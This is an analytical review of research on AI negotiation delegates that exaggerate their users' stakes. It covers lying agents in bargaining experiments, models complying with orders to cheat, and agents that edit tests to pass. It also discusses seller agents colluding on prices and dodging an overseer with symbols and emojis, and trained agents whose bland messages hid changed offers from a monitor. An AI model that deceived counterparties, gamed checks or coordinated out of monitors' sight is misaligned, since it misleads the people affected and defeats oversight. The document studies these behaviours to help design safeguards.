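The agents did not necessarily win because they lied more, since their first bids were also full of lies and nearly always lost. Explicit permission to deceive had made those first bids more deceptive without raising the win rate much. The revision may have taught the agents something else about persuading a client. When Ying and colleagues steered the revision towards honesty, Gemini 2.5 Pro won all its bids, with false claims in about 40% of its turns instead of about 80%, although its false claims per session rose to more than five. Instructions from a revision steered towards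 deception carried over better to new scenarios. Agents running on Qwen3-Max won every bid with them, compared with 67% using instructions from a revision steered towards honesty. The client was always a model from 2024 with no way to check a claim, so these results are probably close to the best a lying bidder could achieve.

### False or misleading limit prices

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) came closer to measuring claims about stakes, because they scored honesty only on what agents claimed about their own limit prices. Two agents running on the same model haggled over groceries such as a kilogram of rice or a can of tuna. For up to six rounds, both agents sent a message and an offer at the same time. They traded at the midpoint of their offers once the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's. The buyer's limit was always above the seller's,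 so both could gain from a deal. The researchers varied which side knew the other's limit and ran 320 trials with each of five models.

A judge model rated honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true claims, and 2 meant keeping quiet without lying. Agents that knew both limits averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, whichever model they ran on, so they typically misled the other side without quite lying. For example, a seller might call $1.95 a fair price for something it would have sold for $1.29.

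Some of the agents' lies were outright. In one trial, a seller running on Claude Opus 4.7 claimed a minimum about a dollar above its true one. No seller in these trials had a true limit above $3.88, so this seller's inflation ratio must have been at least about 1.25. One case doesn't establish the average, but Miceli-Barone and colleagues gave every agent a known limit, so someone could calculate the ratio from their transcripts wherever an agent stated a figure for its limit.

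Misleading the other side did not bring better deals. Game theory predicts that the side with more information will get most of the gain from trade (the gap between the two limits). Here it got less than half with every model, as the buyer's shares show:

| Model | Buyer's share when both know both limits | Buyer's share when only the seller knows both | Buyer's share when only the buyer knows both |
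|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.9% | 70.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.4% | 69.4% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.3% | 66.1% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1% | 59.2% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.1% | 58.3% | 34.5% |

Miceli-Barone and colleagues argue that the uninformed side made ambitious offers and the informed side moved towards them, while the informed side's misleading claims were not credible enough to affect the price. This explanation seems plausible, but they did not compare these agents with honest ones that had the same information. Nobody can therefore tell from these results whether the misleading claims were useless or saved the informed side from doing even worse.

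Training made the agents tougher and less honest. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and rewarded it only for its share of the gain. Prices moved in the trained side's favour by 35% to 47% of the available gain. The honesty score fell by about 0.35 for trained buyers and by up to 0.72 for trained sellers. With one training method, the average price rose above what the untrained buyers could afford, so they lost money on the deals they accepted.

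Nobody had rewarded the model for lying, so a company that trains a delegate to get good deals may get a less honest one without asking for it. However, this was one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a single model to negotiate against itself. In their example, its messages stayed as bland as before while its offers went past what the other side could accept, so a monitor that read only the messages would have missed the change.

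### Exaggerated importance

Puffery is the behaviour most like overstating stakes. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) defines it as exaggerated, subjective and unverifiable claims that inflate the importance or quality of one's own proposals or abilities. In the study, four agents, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, debated a question over several rounds. In the competitive version, the agents were told that the debate was a zero-sum game with one winner and that the loser would be removed from the platform.

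Ma and colleagues scored the agents on puffery, inflammatory language, attacks on rivals and flattery, and combined the results into one score. The threat raised the combined score from 0.07 to 0.19 on questions with a correct answer, from 0.25 to 1.15 on open research questions, and from 0.27 to 1.18 on persuasive essays. Puffery was the most common of the four behaviours under the threat, and almost the only one that appeared without it.

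Other agents can't look up how much someone cares about an outcome, so claims about stakes resemble the essays more than the factual questions, and puffery would probably be common in them. The threat was extreme, though, and few people will tell a delegate that it faces removal if it loses an argument about a workshop.

Changing the setting could also reduce this behaviour. When Ma and colleagues added a judge that commented on each proposal's merits after every round, the combined score fell from 1.18 to 0.71 on the essays and from 1.15 to 0.55 on the research questions. An aggregator that asks for reasons and responds to them might have a similar effect. But adding the judge also lowered the share of correct answers on the factual questions from 20% to 10%.

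Even this does not measure overstated stakes. The agents were exaggerating their own arguments, and they had no principals whose interests they could overstate. Li and colleagues' category of manipulation includes false urgency and might catch some inflated stakes, but their judges differed most in how they interpreted that category. Auction experiments compare bids with values that the researchers assigned, but a bidder who claims a high value may have to pay for it. None of the studies described here gave each delegate a known stake in a shared decision, let it report a figure without having to pay for a high one, and divided the reported stake by the known one. Designers therefore do not yet know whether to expect delegates to overstate stakes by 10% or tenfold.

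### What lying was worth

Zhu and colleagues estimated how lying related to results in 3,270 deals that covered several issues. An agent that told one more lie per message than its opponent got 3.2 percentage points more of the joint gain on average. Most pairs differed by much less than that. A gap of one standard deviation, about 0.58 lies per message, was associated with an extra 1.9 percentage points, or $190 on a joint gain of $10,000.

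A second judge model rated how suitable each agent seemed for repeat business. Agents that scored one standard deviation above their opponents got 1.8 points less of the gain. This could mean that hard bargaining helps an agent in one deal but hurts it in later ones, which would be some protection in a yard where the same three households keep meeting. But the judge read the whole negotiation, and its ratings covered reciprocity and collaboration, so it may simply have given agents lower ratings for bargaining hard.

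Neither figure proves cause and effect. Zhu and colleagues controlled for which two models were negotiating, but a side that is already winning may get both more chances to bluff and a larger share. GPT-5 had the highest average share, 58%, but told 0.23 lies per message, well below the rates for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2.

### Stronger and weaker delegates

A person with a better delegate can get more out of a negotiation without any lying. Anthropic measured this in Project Deal by running four parallel copies of the market, based on the same interviews. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. The participants carried out the deals from one of the all-Opus markets, where the 69 agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

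In the mixed markets, people with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than people with a Haiku agent. For items that sold more than once across the four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Both differences are more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $20. Rowan's agent paid $65 for the folding bike, but only $38 in another market where Haiku represented the same seller. The price estimates cover only completed deals, so part of the advantage may have come from finding better deals rather than haggling better.

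The people represented by the weaker agent, Haiku, did not seem to notice. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was even-handed, participants rated individual deals 4.05 on average for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. A designer therefore can't rely on complaints to find out that some delegates are weaker than others.

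In Project Deal, Anthropic recorded prices but not whether the agents' claims were true, so we can't tell whether Opus gained anything by exaggerating. Separate evidence shows no simple link between capability and honesty. Li and colleagues found that a model's performance rank did not predict how often it sent misaligned emails, and they found no sign that stronger models singled out weaker ones.

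In a group decision, a delegate's skill can distort the estimated stakes in the same way as exaggeration. If Ana's delegate argues her case well and Ben's argues his badly, an aggregator that estimates the stakes from their messages may put Ana at 36 and Ben at 8, even if neither delegate says anything false. People who speak for themselves may be even worse off. In one of Zhu and colleagues' exercises, students at the end of a negotiation course tried to sell a property to GPT-5 and got 39.7% of the gain on average. When they negotiated a job offer with several issues, they got 53.8%, which was statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

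### Whether instructions matter

Some participants in Project Deal asked their agents to be nice to colleagues, and others asked for hard bargaining. One told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which participants wanted aggression, and found that asking for it had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid. Sellers who wanted aggression got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. When Anthropic controlled for asking price, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer significant.

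That adjustment may remove some of the exaggeration we want to measure. A seller who wants to bargain hard might give the agent an inflated asking price. The exaggeration would then be in the price rather than the tone, and a comparison between sellers with the same asking price would miss it. It is just as possible that sellers who wanted to bargain hard asked for more because they had more valuable things to sell. Anthropic did not assign the instructions at random, so its results can't separate the two explanations.

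Anthropic notes a tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's demographic characteristics and prompting strategies affected how well their agents did. The two results may be compatible. Instructions can include much more than an order to lowball, and someone who explains their priorities and limits clearly could do better without sounding any tougher. Project Deal was also small, and its participants all worked at an AI company, so their instructions may have varied less than the public's would. If Imas and colleagues' finding carries over to group decisions, some people would have more influence than others even if everyone used the same model.

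### When delegates help the other side

Delegates can also benefit the people they deal with. In the *Choose Your Agent* bargaining experiment, they raised their users' gains and helped the other participants. A delegate can do this by spotting trades that people overlook, such as conceding on a start date that matters little to its user in return for a higher salary that matters a lot.

Some of Zhu and colleagues' results point the same way. In a job-offer negotiation, pairs of business students reached 87% of the largest possible joint gain on average, and pairs of GPT-5 agents reached 96%. If two students split their 87% evenly, each gets about 44% of the maximum. A person facing a delegate that could raise the joint gain to 96% would get the same amount from a 45.5% share, so the delegate could take up to 54.5% before that person was worse off than with a student who split evenly. That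 is 4.5 points more than an even split, which is over twice the 1.9 points that went with a typical gap in lying. Weaker negotiators offer no such margin, since pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents without extra planning tools reached only 80%, less than the students did.

This is more reassuring for some decisions than for others. When a salary, a start date and a bonus are all negotiable, both sides may welcome a delegate that exaggerates a little and finds better trades. In the yard case, the only question is whether the workshop gets built. Unless money changes hands, there is nothing to trade, and a false report that stops the workshop leaves Ana worse off.

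## Finding out who introduces the exaggeration

Suppose Ben's delegate reports −20 for the workshop, and an auditor establishes that his true stake is −10. The inflation ratio of 2 doesn't show who doubled the figure. Ben may have ordered his delegate to double it. He may have told the delegate that his stake was −20, which it passed on unchanged. The delegate may have doubled the figure itself as a tactic. Or it may have misjudged him, mistaking a few grumbles about noise for a strong objection.

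The aggregator receives the same −20 in all four cases, but the cases need different remedies. For instance, forbidding the delegate to lie does nothing if Ben gave it a false figure that it cannot check.

An auditor who can read Ben's conversation with his delegate can split the ratio into two factors: the figure Ben gave divided by his true stake, and the figure the delegate reported divided by the one Ben gave. If Ben's true stake is −10, he says −15 and the delegate reports −18, the ratio of 1.8 is 1.5 × 1.2. Ben introduced the factor of 1.5, and the conversation also shows whether he told the delegate to exaggerate further. If he didn't, the auditor can run the delegate again on the same conversation under a truthful rule, where exaggerating brings no advantage. Provided the delegate understands the rule, the extra factor of 1.2 should disappear if it was a tactic and remain if it was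 a misjudgement.

### When the user orders it

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest evidence on orders to cheat. In its main task, people saw ten rolls of a die and reported them, earning one cent per pip. The rolls added up to 35, but anyone who reported ten sixes earned 60 cents, an inflation ratio of about 1.7.

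In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to do it in one of three ways.

| How people reported | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls themselves | Every report matched the roll | About 95% |
| Writing a rule for each face of the die | Every rule matched the face | About 75% |
| Choosing one of three sets of example reports to train the program | Choosing the accurate set | About 50% |
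| Setting a seven-step dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | Choosing the accuracy end | About 15% |

In a second experiment with 801 people, those offered a program could decline it. About half of them delegated, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how explicit people's instructions have to be. Someone who writes rules has to tell the program to report a 1 as a 6, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the program and avoid feeling like a cheat.

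The 15% probably overstates the effect somewhat, because only one of the seven settings counted as honest, and anyone one step away from it counted as a partial cheat. But *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, says that between a third and a half cheated fully. The 95% may also be slightly too high, because the rolls appeared on a screen where the researchers could see them, and people tend to be more honest in that situation.

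Most people will instruct a delegate in ordinary language, and the results there are milder. When 390 people wrote instructions for the same task, about 25% said they had asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as in the group that wrote rules. Independent human raters who read the instructions put the share at 40%. The participants did not ask for more cheating from a chatbot than from a human agent. So people may not ask for much more cheating through a chat window than they would from a human agent, but an app that adds a slider for how hard to bargain would give them something close to the dial.

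The larger difference was in how agents responded to the instructions. Köbis and colleagues gave the written instructions to 975 other people and to GPT-4, and paid the people a bonus for doing what the writer wanted. When the instructions asked for full cheating, 42% of the human agents complied, while GPT-4 complied in 93% of cases, according to the institute's summary. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 98% of cases, and Llama 3.3 in 79%.

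In a second task, closer to ordinary life, people earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross as a tax. When asked to declare nothing, 26% of human agents and 61% of AI agents complied. In each group, 35% refused and declared everything. The gap arose because 39% of the human agents declared part of the income, compared with only 4% of the AI agents. If agents respond to orders to overstate stakes in the same way, a human representative might often exaggerate less than asked, while an AI delegate would usually either refuse or exaggerate as much as asked.

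The researchers also tried to stop the models by adding one of three messages: a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, or a ban on misreporting under any circumstances. They placed each message either in the system prompt, which an operator writes and the user doesn't see, or at the end of the user's own instructions. In the die task, any of the messages made GPT-4 mostly honest. The three newer models mostly kept cheating unless the ban came at the end of the user's instructions. In the tax task, milder messages in that position also worked for every model except Llama.

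A user who wants to cheat won't add such a ban, so the delegate's provider or the organiser of the decision would have to insert it. The ban would also have to be specific, which is harder for stakes than for dice. The models could see the true roll and compare it with the report. A delegate told to "make it sound serious" has no true figure to compare with its claim, unless someone recorded Ben's stake before he gave the instruction.

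These models date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the die and tax tasks on 2026 models. The compliance rates are therefore a reason to test current delegates, but they don't show how current delegates behave.

### Why people hold back when they speak for themselves

Human agents may refuse to cheat partly because they dislike lying, even when nobody can catch them. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 experiments in which more than 44,000 people in 47 countries privately observed a random result and earned more by reporting a higher one. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. For example, if honest reports would earn 50 cents on average and the highest report would earn $1, people would earn about 62 cents. Raising the payments 500-fold or repeating the task up to 50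 times made little difference.

Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments with over 1,600 people to find out why. Participants inflated their reports less when the experimenter could see the true result. They lied more often when the high result was common, presumably because a false claim to it looked less suspicious. Raising its true frequency from 10% to 60% increased the share who lied by almost 30 percentage points. But changing what people believed about others' reports had no significant effect. The explanation that best fits these results is that people want both to be honest and to look honest.

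A delegate weakens both motives. Ben doesn't have to say anything false to Ana himself, and if the claim looks absurd he can blame the software. An organiser could restore some of the pressure by asking each user to approve the exact figure, then publishing the claim under the user's name. The pressure would still be weaker than in the laboratory, because Ana can't check Ben's stake the way an experimenter can check a die.

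Users can also get a dishonest delegate without telling it to lie, by choosing one with a record of dishonesty. In a supplementary experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people who saw agents' past reports of die rolls preferred the dishonest agents, and they chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest people. If an app store ranked delegates by how often their users got their way, the ranking could favour delegates that exaggerate. Letting people speak for themselves helps, and 74% of participants in the die and tax tasks said they would rather do that in future.

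### When the user inflates what the delegate hears

Ben might instead give his delegate a false figure and let it negotiate honestly with that. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, works out when this benefits the user. He treats a delegate as a fixed function that turns each report from its user into one action, such as a bid. The user can't choose the action directly, but can get any action that some report would produce. Dube calls these actions the delegate's reach.

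The gain from lying to the delegate then follows almost from the definitions. Let U(a) be the expected value to the user of action a, at the user's true stakes, and let π(t) be the action that follows report t. If the truth is θ, the most that a false report can gain is

G = max over reports t of U(π(t)) − U(π(θ)).

Choosing a report amounts to choosing an action within reach, so G also equals

W = max over reachable actions a of U(a) − U(π(θ)).

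W is the delegate's within-range regret, which is how much worse its action on an honest report is for the user than the best action that any report could have led it to take. When W is zero, the user can't do better by misreporting. Dube calls a delegate loyal if it always picks the best action for the user among those it can produce, so W is zero for a loyal delegate.

Suppose Ana's delegate is bidding for a workbench that is worth 200 to her. The highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, and the only rival's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 300. A bid of b wins with probability b/300 and gains Ana 200 − b if it wins, so its expected value is (200 − b)·b/300. The best bid is 100, half her value, with an expected value of 33.3.

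Suppose the delegate's provider adds a prudence rule that limits bids to 40% of the reported value. If Ana honestly reports 200, the delegate bids 80, which brings 32. If she reports 250, the limit is 100 and she gets the bid she wanted. The rule gives her a reason to inflate her report by a factor of 1.25, and once she does, it no longer changes the bid. She gains only 1.3 by lying, so a large inflation ratio doesn't necessarily mean a large gain.

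A delegate that passes on what Ben says has the same problem in the yard. Under simple addition, an honest −10 isn't Ben's most effective claim, and if he says −20, his delegate will submit −20. If the delegate instead works out the most effective claim itself, Ben has no reason to lie to it, but the delegate then exaggerates to the aggregator. So if delegates are forbidden to exaggerate but the decision rule stays the same, users may just exaggerate to their delegates instead.

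A truthful rule removes that motive only if the delegate reports the figures it is given. Suppose a provider worries about inflated claims and makes its delegates reduce every figure by 20%. Ben's true figure is −10, and reporting −10 would serve him best, but his delegate would report −8. He can get it to report −10 by telling it −12.5, so the discount gives him a reason to exaggerate.

### Why a guardrail can't have every advantage

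Dube generalises the workbench example to any restriction that removes some of a delegate's possible actions. He proves that, when the user has a single best action, no such restriction can have all three of these properties:

- it is binding, so an honest report no longer leads to the user's best action;
- it is truthful, so an honest report is still the best one to give;
- it preserves capability, so some report still leads to the user's best action.

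If the best action can still be reached and an honest report does as well as any other, the honest report must lead to the best action, so the restriction isn't binding.

The 40% rule is binding and preserves capability, so Ana has a reason to lie. If the provider banned all bids above 40, no report would get her best bid and she would have no reason to lie, but she would get less from the delegate. In general, an honest user's loss is the part that a false report could recover plus the part that no report could. Under the 40% rule, a false report could recover all of Ana's 1.3 loss. A designer can shift the loss between the two parts but can't eliminate it while the restriction binds.

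The delegate can sometimes limit the damage by taking the restriction into account when it chooses. If a filter alters the delegate's choice afterwards, a user gains by anticipating the filter. The user can't gain this way when the delegate picks the best option from a permitted list, but still loses any options the list leaves out.

Dube applies the same reasoning to the safety training of language models. He suggests that users have a reason to word their requests cleverly if a model's safeguards change its answer to an honest request but clever wording still gets the original answer. This is an interpretation of the theorem, and his experiment does not test it directly.

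### What the test on 25 models found

In July 2026, Dube had 25 models from five providers bid in the auction just described, for users with values from 100 to 300. He gave each model 25 different reports, from 50 to 650, and recorded its bid for each. Without telling the model, he then counted bids in full up to 40 and only 40% of any amount above that.

With every model, users could gain by reporting more than their true value. For example, seventeen of the models bid half of whatever value the user reported, so a user who honestly reported a value of 200 got a bid of 100, which the cap cut to 64. The reduced bid brings the user 29.0, compared with 33.3 for an effective bid of 100. To get an effective bid close to 100, the user has to report about 380, nearly twice the true value. Averaged over the values tested, the best report was between 1.2 and 1.8 times the true value, depending on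 the model.

Dube removed the ordinary incentive to misreport by making the winner pay the second-highest bid. The cap alone still produced an average ratio of 1.54 with the five models he tried. With a hard cap of 40, honest reporting was best for all 25, but they lost an average of 16.2 in value compared with bidding freely.

He also tested the permitted list by having five models choose from a menu of bids. Four picked the best bid when the user reported honestly. GPT-4o bid too high, so its users would have gained by understating their value. Telling the models the formula for the cap worked less well. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted to it almost perfectly, but the other three bid worse than when they weren't told about it. A provider that wants users to report honestly may do better to show the delegate its options than to explain a restriction and rely on the delegate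 to calculate the right bid.

Seventeen of the models followed the same bidding formula, so the cap was bound to produce the same inflation for each, and the evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests. Dube imposed the cap himself, in a simplified auction with one rival. No people took part, so the ratios show only how much a user should inflate, which may differ from how much users do. To exploit the cap, a user would have to notice that something was reducing the bids and guess by how much, which might take many auctions. The experiment confirms that capable models bid sensibly enough for the theory to apply to them.

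### Estimating the gain, and why the estimate expires

The operator of a system of delegates can estimate the gain from lying to a delegate in much the same way. The operator draws a set of plausible stakes for all the participants, gives the delegate the honest report and many false ones, and values each result at the true stakes. Averaging over many draws gives an expected gain for each false report, and the largest of these gains is the estimate of W. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many. Exact calculation is usually infeasible because the number of combinations of stakes grows too quickly with the number of participants.

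If the tester never tries the false report that works best, the estimate from sampling will be too low, no matter how many draws the tester takes. Dube recommends searching from many starting points and reporting an upper bound instead of the best guess.

An estimate holds only for the version of the delegate that the tester sampled. A new model may react differently to the same report, and providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. Dube proves that if an update changes no delegate's action by more than Δ, the gain from lying rises by at most 2·L·n·Δ, where n is the number of delegates and L measures how strongly a change in actions affects anyone's payoff. An operator could therefore add up the changes over successive updates and test again only when the total becomes too large.

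For a yes-or-no decision like the workshop, it is safer to test again after every update. The limit is only valid if a small change in the reports has a small effect on everyone, but here a change in the sum from +0.1 to −0.1 stops the workshop, and Ana loses 30. The operator also has to find out when an update has happened, which may require a contract with the provider or a regular check with fixed questions.

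### When users hold information back

Users can also mislead a delegate by telling it too little. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) models two people who each have an AI representative. Each person's preference is a point on a line, and the group's decision is the average of the positions the two representatives express. A representative starts from what it assumes about people in general and moves towards its user's true position as the user reveals more. Revealing more takes effort, so each person weighs that effort against the distance between the decision and what they want.

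Nobody reveals everything in this model, and people who disagree reveal more than people who agree. Suppose the representatives assume 0 by default and both people want 3. With the simple functions that Chen and colleagues use for their illustrations, each person does best to reveal two thirds of the way to 3, because each relies partly on the other's effort, and the group settles on 2. If one person wants 3 and the other wants −3, each reveals eight ninths of the way, and the group settles on 0, as it would have without representatives.

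Users in this model can withhold information but can't lie. If they could lie, two people who both want 3 might claim to want 4.5, and representatives that moved two thirds of the way to that figure would express 3. Each person would have an inflation ratio of 1.5, but the group would still get what both want. Penalizing that ratio would make the decision worse. A delegate that understates what people tell it gives them a reason to exaggerate, and the remedy is to make it easier for them to explain themselves fully.

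### When the delegate adds it

Delegates also exaggerate without being told to, as those in the bargaining experiments did when they invented rival quotes and limits. For recent models, the closest other evidence comes from agents that cheat to complete a task, for example by editing the test meant to check their work. A delegate that treats winning for its user as the task may exaggerate for a similar reason.

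Models differ widely in how often they cheat. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) placed agents in teams and recorded how many cheated. With a silent teammate, the rate was 0% for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, 78% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate varied greatly with its teammate's conduct, from 45% with an honest teammate to 98% with a dishonest one.

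A clean record in one test doesn't guarantee one elsewhere. In *CheatBench* (2026), which covers several kinds of cheating, agents that rarely cheated in one category sometimes cheated often in another. The nine agents' overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Newer models were not generally better, since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less on matched tasks than several of their successors.

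A designer also cannot find out by asking the model. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) compared models' choices in 200 written dilemmas with their behaviour on coding tasks that they could not complete honestly. Willingness to take a shortcut in the dilemmas was only weakly related to cheating on the tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.30 across just five models. In the main comparison, the agent clearly explained the problem to the user in only 27% of cheating episodes.

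None of these experiments involved a delegate stating anyone's stakes, so a designer can't use them to predict how much a given model will inflate. They do suggest testing the exact model in the exact task, with neutral instructions and a user whose stakes the tester has fixed. The wording of the task also matters. In a *CheatBench* chess task, agents cheated far less when the researchers asked them to demonstrate their ability against other players instead of asking them to beat the best chess programs. Similarly, a delegate told to "stop the workshop" may exaggerate more than one told to "tell the group what the workshop would mean for Ben."

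### When nobody intended it

A delegate can misstate its user's stakes even if both are trying to be accurate. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) helped 12 people in the UK build agents to represent their preferences about home energy. A language model wrote a description of each person from their answers to a detailed survey. Each person then corrected the description in an interview of about an hour and tried out the resulting agent. Afterwards, the person and the agent separately answered questions about five new situations, such as charging an electric car or accepting interruptions to the power supply.

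Most participants thought their agents represented them well, and some felt that the agents expressed their preferences better than they could themselves. But the participants' and agents' separate answers matched less well than this suggests. The agents were more decisive than the people, gave more abstract reasons and resembled each other more.

A delegate that is more decisive than the person it represents can turn uncertainty into exaggeration. If Ben thinks the noise might harm him by anything from 2 to 18, a delegate that reports him as firmly opposed has left out the lower estimates, which favour Ana. Delegates can also distort the result by making people seem too similar. Suppose the three delegates in the yard get everyone's side right but report a typical intensity of 15 for each household. This turns the rule back into a head count. The sum is 15 − 15 − 15 = −15, so the workshop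 loses although the true total is +8. Two of the three figures are too large and Ana's is too small, even though no one tried to gain by it.

*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) describes a related fault in models that imitate individual users in political discussion. The models amplified each person's most noticeable traits, making the imitation more extreme than the original, and did so more for some political profiles than others. The researchers attribute this to how the models are trained rather than to the wording of the prompts. If the same thing happens in a delegate's interview, a person might mention noise twice and be represented as caring about little else.

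The size of these distortions in group decisions is still unknown. Fell's sample was small, and he chose a topic on which few people have settled views, so some of the mismatch may come from participants who would have answered differently on another day. Imitating someone's political posts is also a different task from estimating how much a workshop would burden them. But delegates that run on the same model are likely to make the same mistake about everyone, so their errors may not cancel out when their estimates are added together.

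Prohibitions and penalties can't correct an error that the delegate has no sign it made. Asking users to approve the report may not catch the error either. Fell's participants had shaped their agents themselves and still trusted them too much, and he warns that taking part in the design can increase trust while hiding the mismatch. A better check, which Fell used, is to ask the user and the delegate the same questions separately, choosing questions whose answers the delegate hasn't seen, and compare their answers before the delegate reports anything to the group.

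## Estimating what delegates can do together

Suppose the neighbours in the yard know each other well enough to reject any claim more than 1.5 times the true value. Ben's delegate can then report at most −15, which leaves a total of 30 − 15 − 12 = +3, and Caro's can report at most −18, which leaves +2. Neither can stop the workshop alone. If both exaggerate, the total is −3 and the workshop does not go ahead. This is coordinated exaggeration, which works because several delegates do it together, whether or not they communicate.

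The more delegates take part, the less each one has to exaggerate. Say the honest total favours a project by M, and k opponents each have a true stake of −s. They can stop the project if each of them inflates by a factor of

1 + M / (k·s).

With M = 80 and s = 2, one delegate acting alone would need to exaggerate by a factor of 41. Twenty acting together would each need a factor of 3, and eighty would each need only 1.5. An auditor who examines one report at a time would probably notice a factor of 41 but not one of 1.5.

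A designer can state a limit on how much delegates can gain by exaggerating together. *SoK* (2026), a survey of economic infrastructure for AI agents, defines a decision rule as (τ, B)-collusion-resistant if no coalition of up to τ participants can raise its members' combined expected value by more than B. In the yard example, with claims limited to one and a half times the truth, B is 0 for a single household and 22 for two, because Ben and Caro together avoid losses of 10 and 12. The guarantee covers only the coalition sizes and kinds of false report the designer specified.

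Coalition members may share the combined gain very unevenly. *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* (2025) analyzes this for rules that divide goods. One rule, maximum Nash welfare, picks the division with the largest product of the participants' values. Under it, a coalition of c people can misreport their values so that one member gets up to c + 1 times what they would get by being honest, but the member who gains least never gets more than twice their honest result. If people take turns picking items instead, one member's gain has no upper limit once two people collude. Members who gain little have less reason to join, so an uneven coalition may need side payments to hold together.

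### Three routes and what they cost

Delegates can agree on their claims by messaging each other. Delegates that run on the same model can exaggerate in the same way without communicating. One person can also control several participants and have all of them exaggerate.

People find it hard to coordinate exaggerated claims. Ben has to find out that Caro also objects, suggest exaggerating to someone who might be offended, settle the figures with her and trust her not to tell Ana. These difficulties grow quickly with numbers, since ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, and any one person can give the plan away. Delegates can find allies, compare interests and calculate the smallest claims that would be enough within seconds. Trust doesn't become easier in the same way, because a delegate still can't be sure what another will report. The risk of discovery may even rise, since messages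 between delegates can leave a log, unlike a chat over the fence.

Acting as several people is hard for a different reason. Someone has to invent the names, write in several voices, keep the stories consistent and perhaps attend a meeting as each of them. A language model can do the writing and record-keeping with almost no human effort. The main remaining difficulty is getting each invented person accepted as a participant.

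People also exaggerate in similar ways without coordinating, as when everyone pads an insurance claim because they assume everyone else does. But people differ in temperament and knowledge, while thousands of delegates may run on one model with the same default instructions. Because the delegates don't have to plan anything, a monitor that reads their messages will find no evidence of coordination. Some definitions of collusion include this case. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), for example, defines collusion by what the participants gain and lose, regardless of intent. That definition suits a designer who wants to protect Ana, because she loses the workshop whether or not the delegates planned it, but it is less suitable for deciding whom to blame.

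### Agreeing through messages

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested what competing sellers do when they can talk to each other. Five sellers and five buyers traded metal in lots over 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. When a bid reached an ask, the trade took place at the midpoint between the two prices. The researchers took $90 as the competitive price. In the settings below, all the sellers ran on GPT-4.1.

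| Setting | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages between sellers | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and urgency | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, oversight and urgency | $96.16 | $450 |

Messages alone had a modest effect on trade prices, and the 95% intervals for the first two settings overlap. The effect on asking prices was clearer. Sellers that could talk kept asking for more than $90 on average, and their asks moved closer together, while sellers that couldn't talk stopped asking for more than the competitive price after about ten rounds.

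Prices rose much more when a message from the company's chief executive added urgency by warning that the agent would be "decommissioned" if it did not maintain healthy profit margins. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the increase may not reflect more collusion, since the same threat could make each seller hold out for higher prices on its own.

An overseeing agent read the sellers' messages and scored them for collusion. The sellers knew this, and once the overseer gave the top score, they could send only five characters at a time. Prices fell, although some sellers kept trying to coordinate with arrows, other symbols and emojis. But oversight made almost no difference to the price when urgency was added. An organiser who relies on monitoring should therefore consider what users tell their delegates, because a user who threatens a delegate may undo its effect.

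The sellers did not clearly benefit from coordinating. They earned less on average with messages than without, though the interval for sellers without messages is very wide ($385 to $919). High asking prices lose sales, which gives buyers some protection. Ana has no such protection, because under simple addition Ben never loses anything by making a larger claim.

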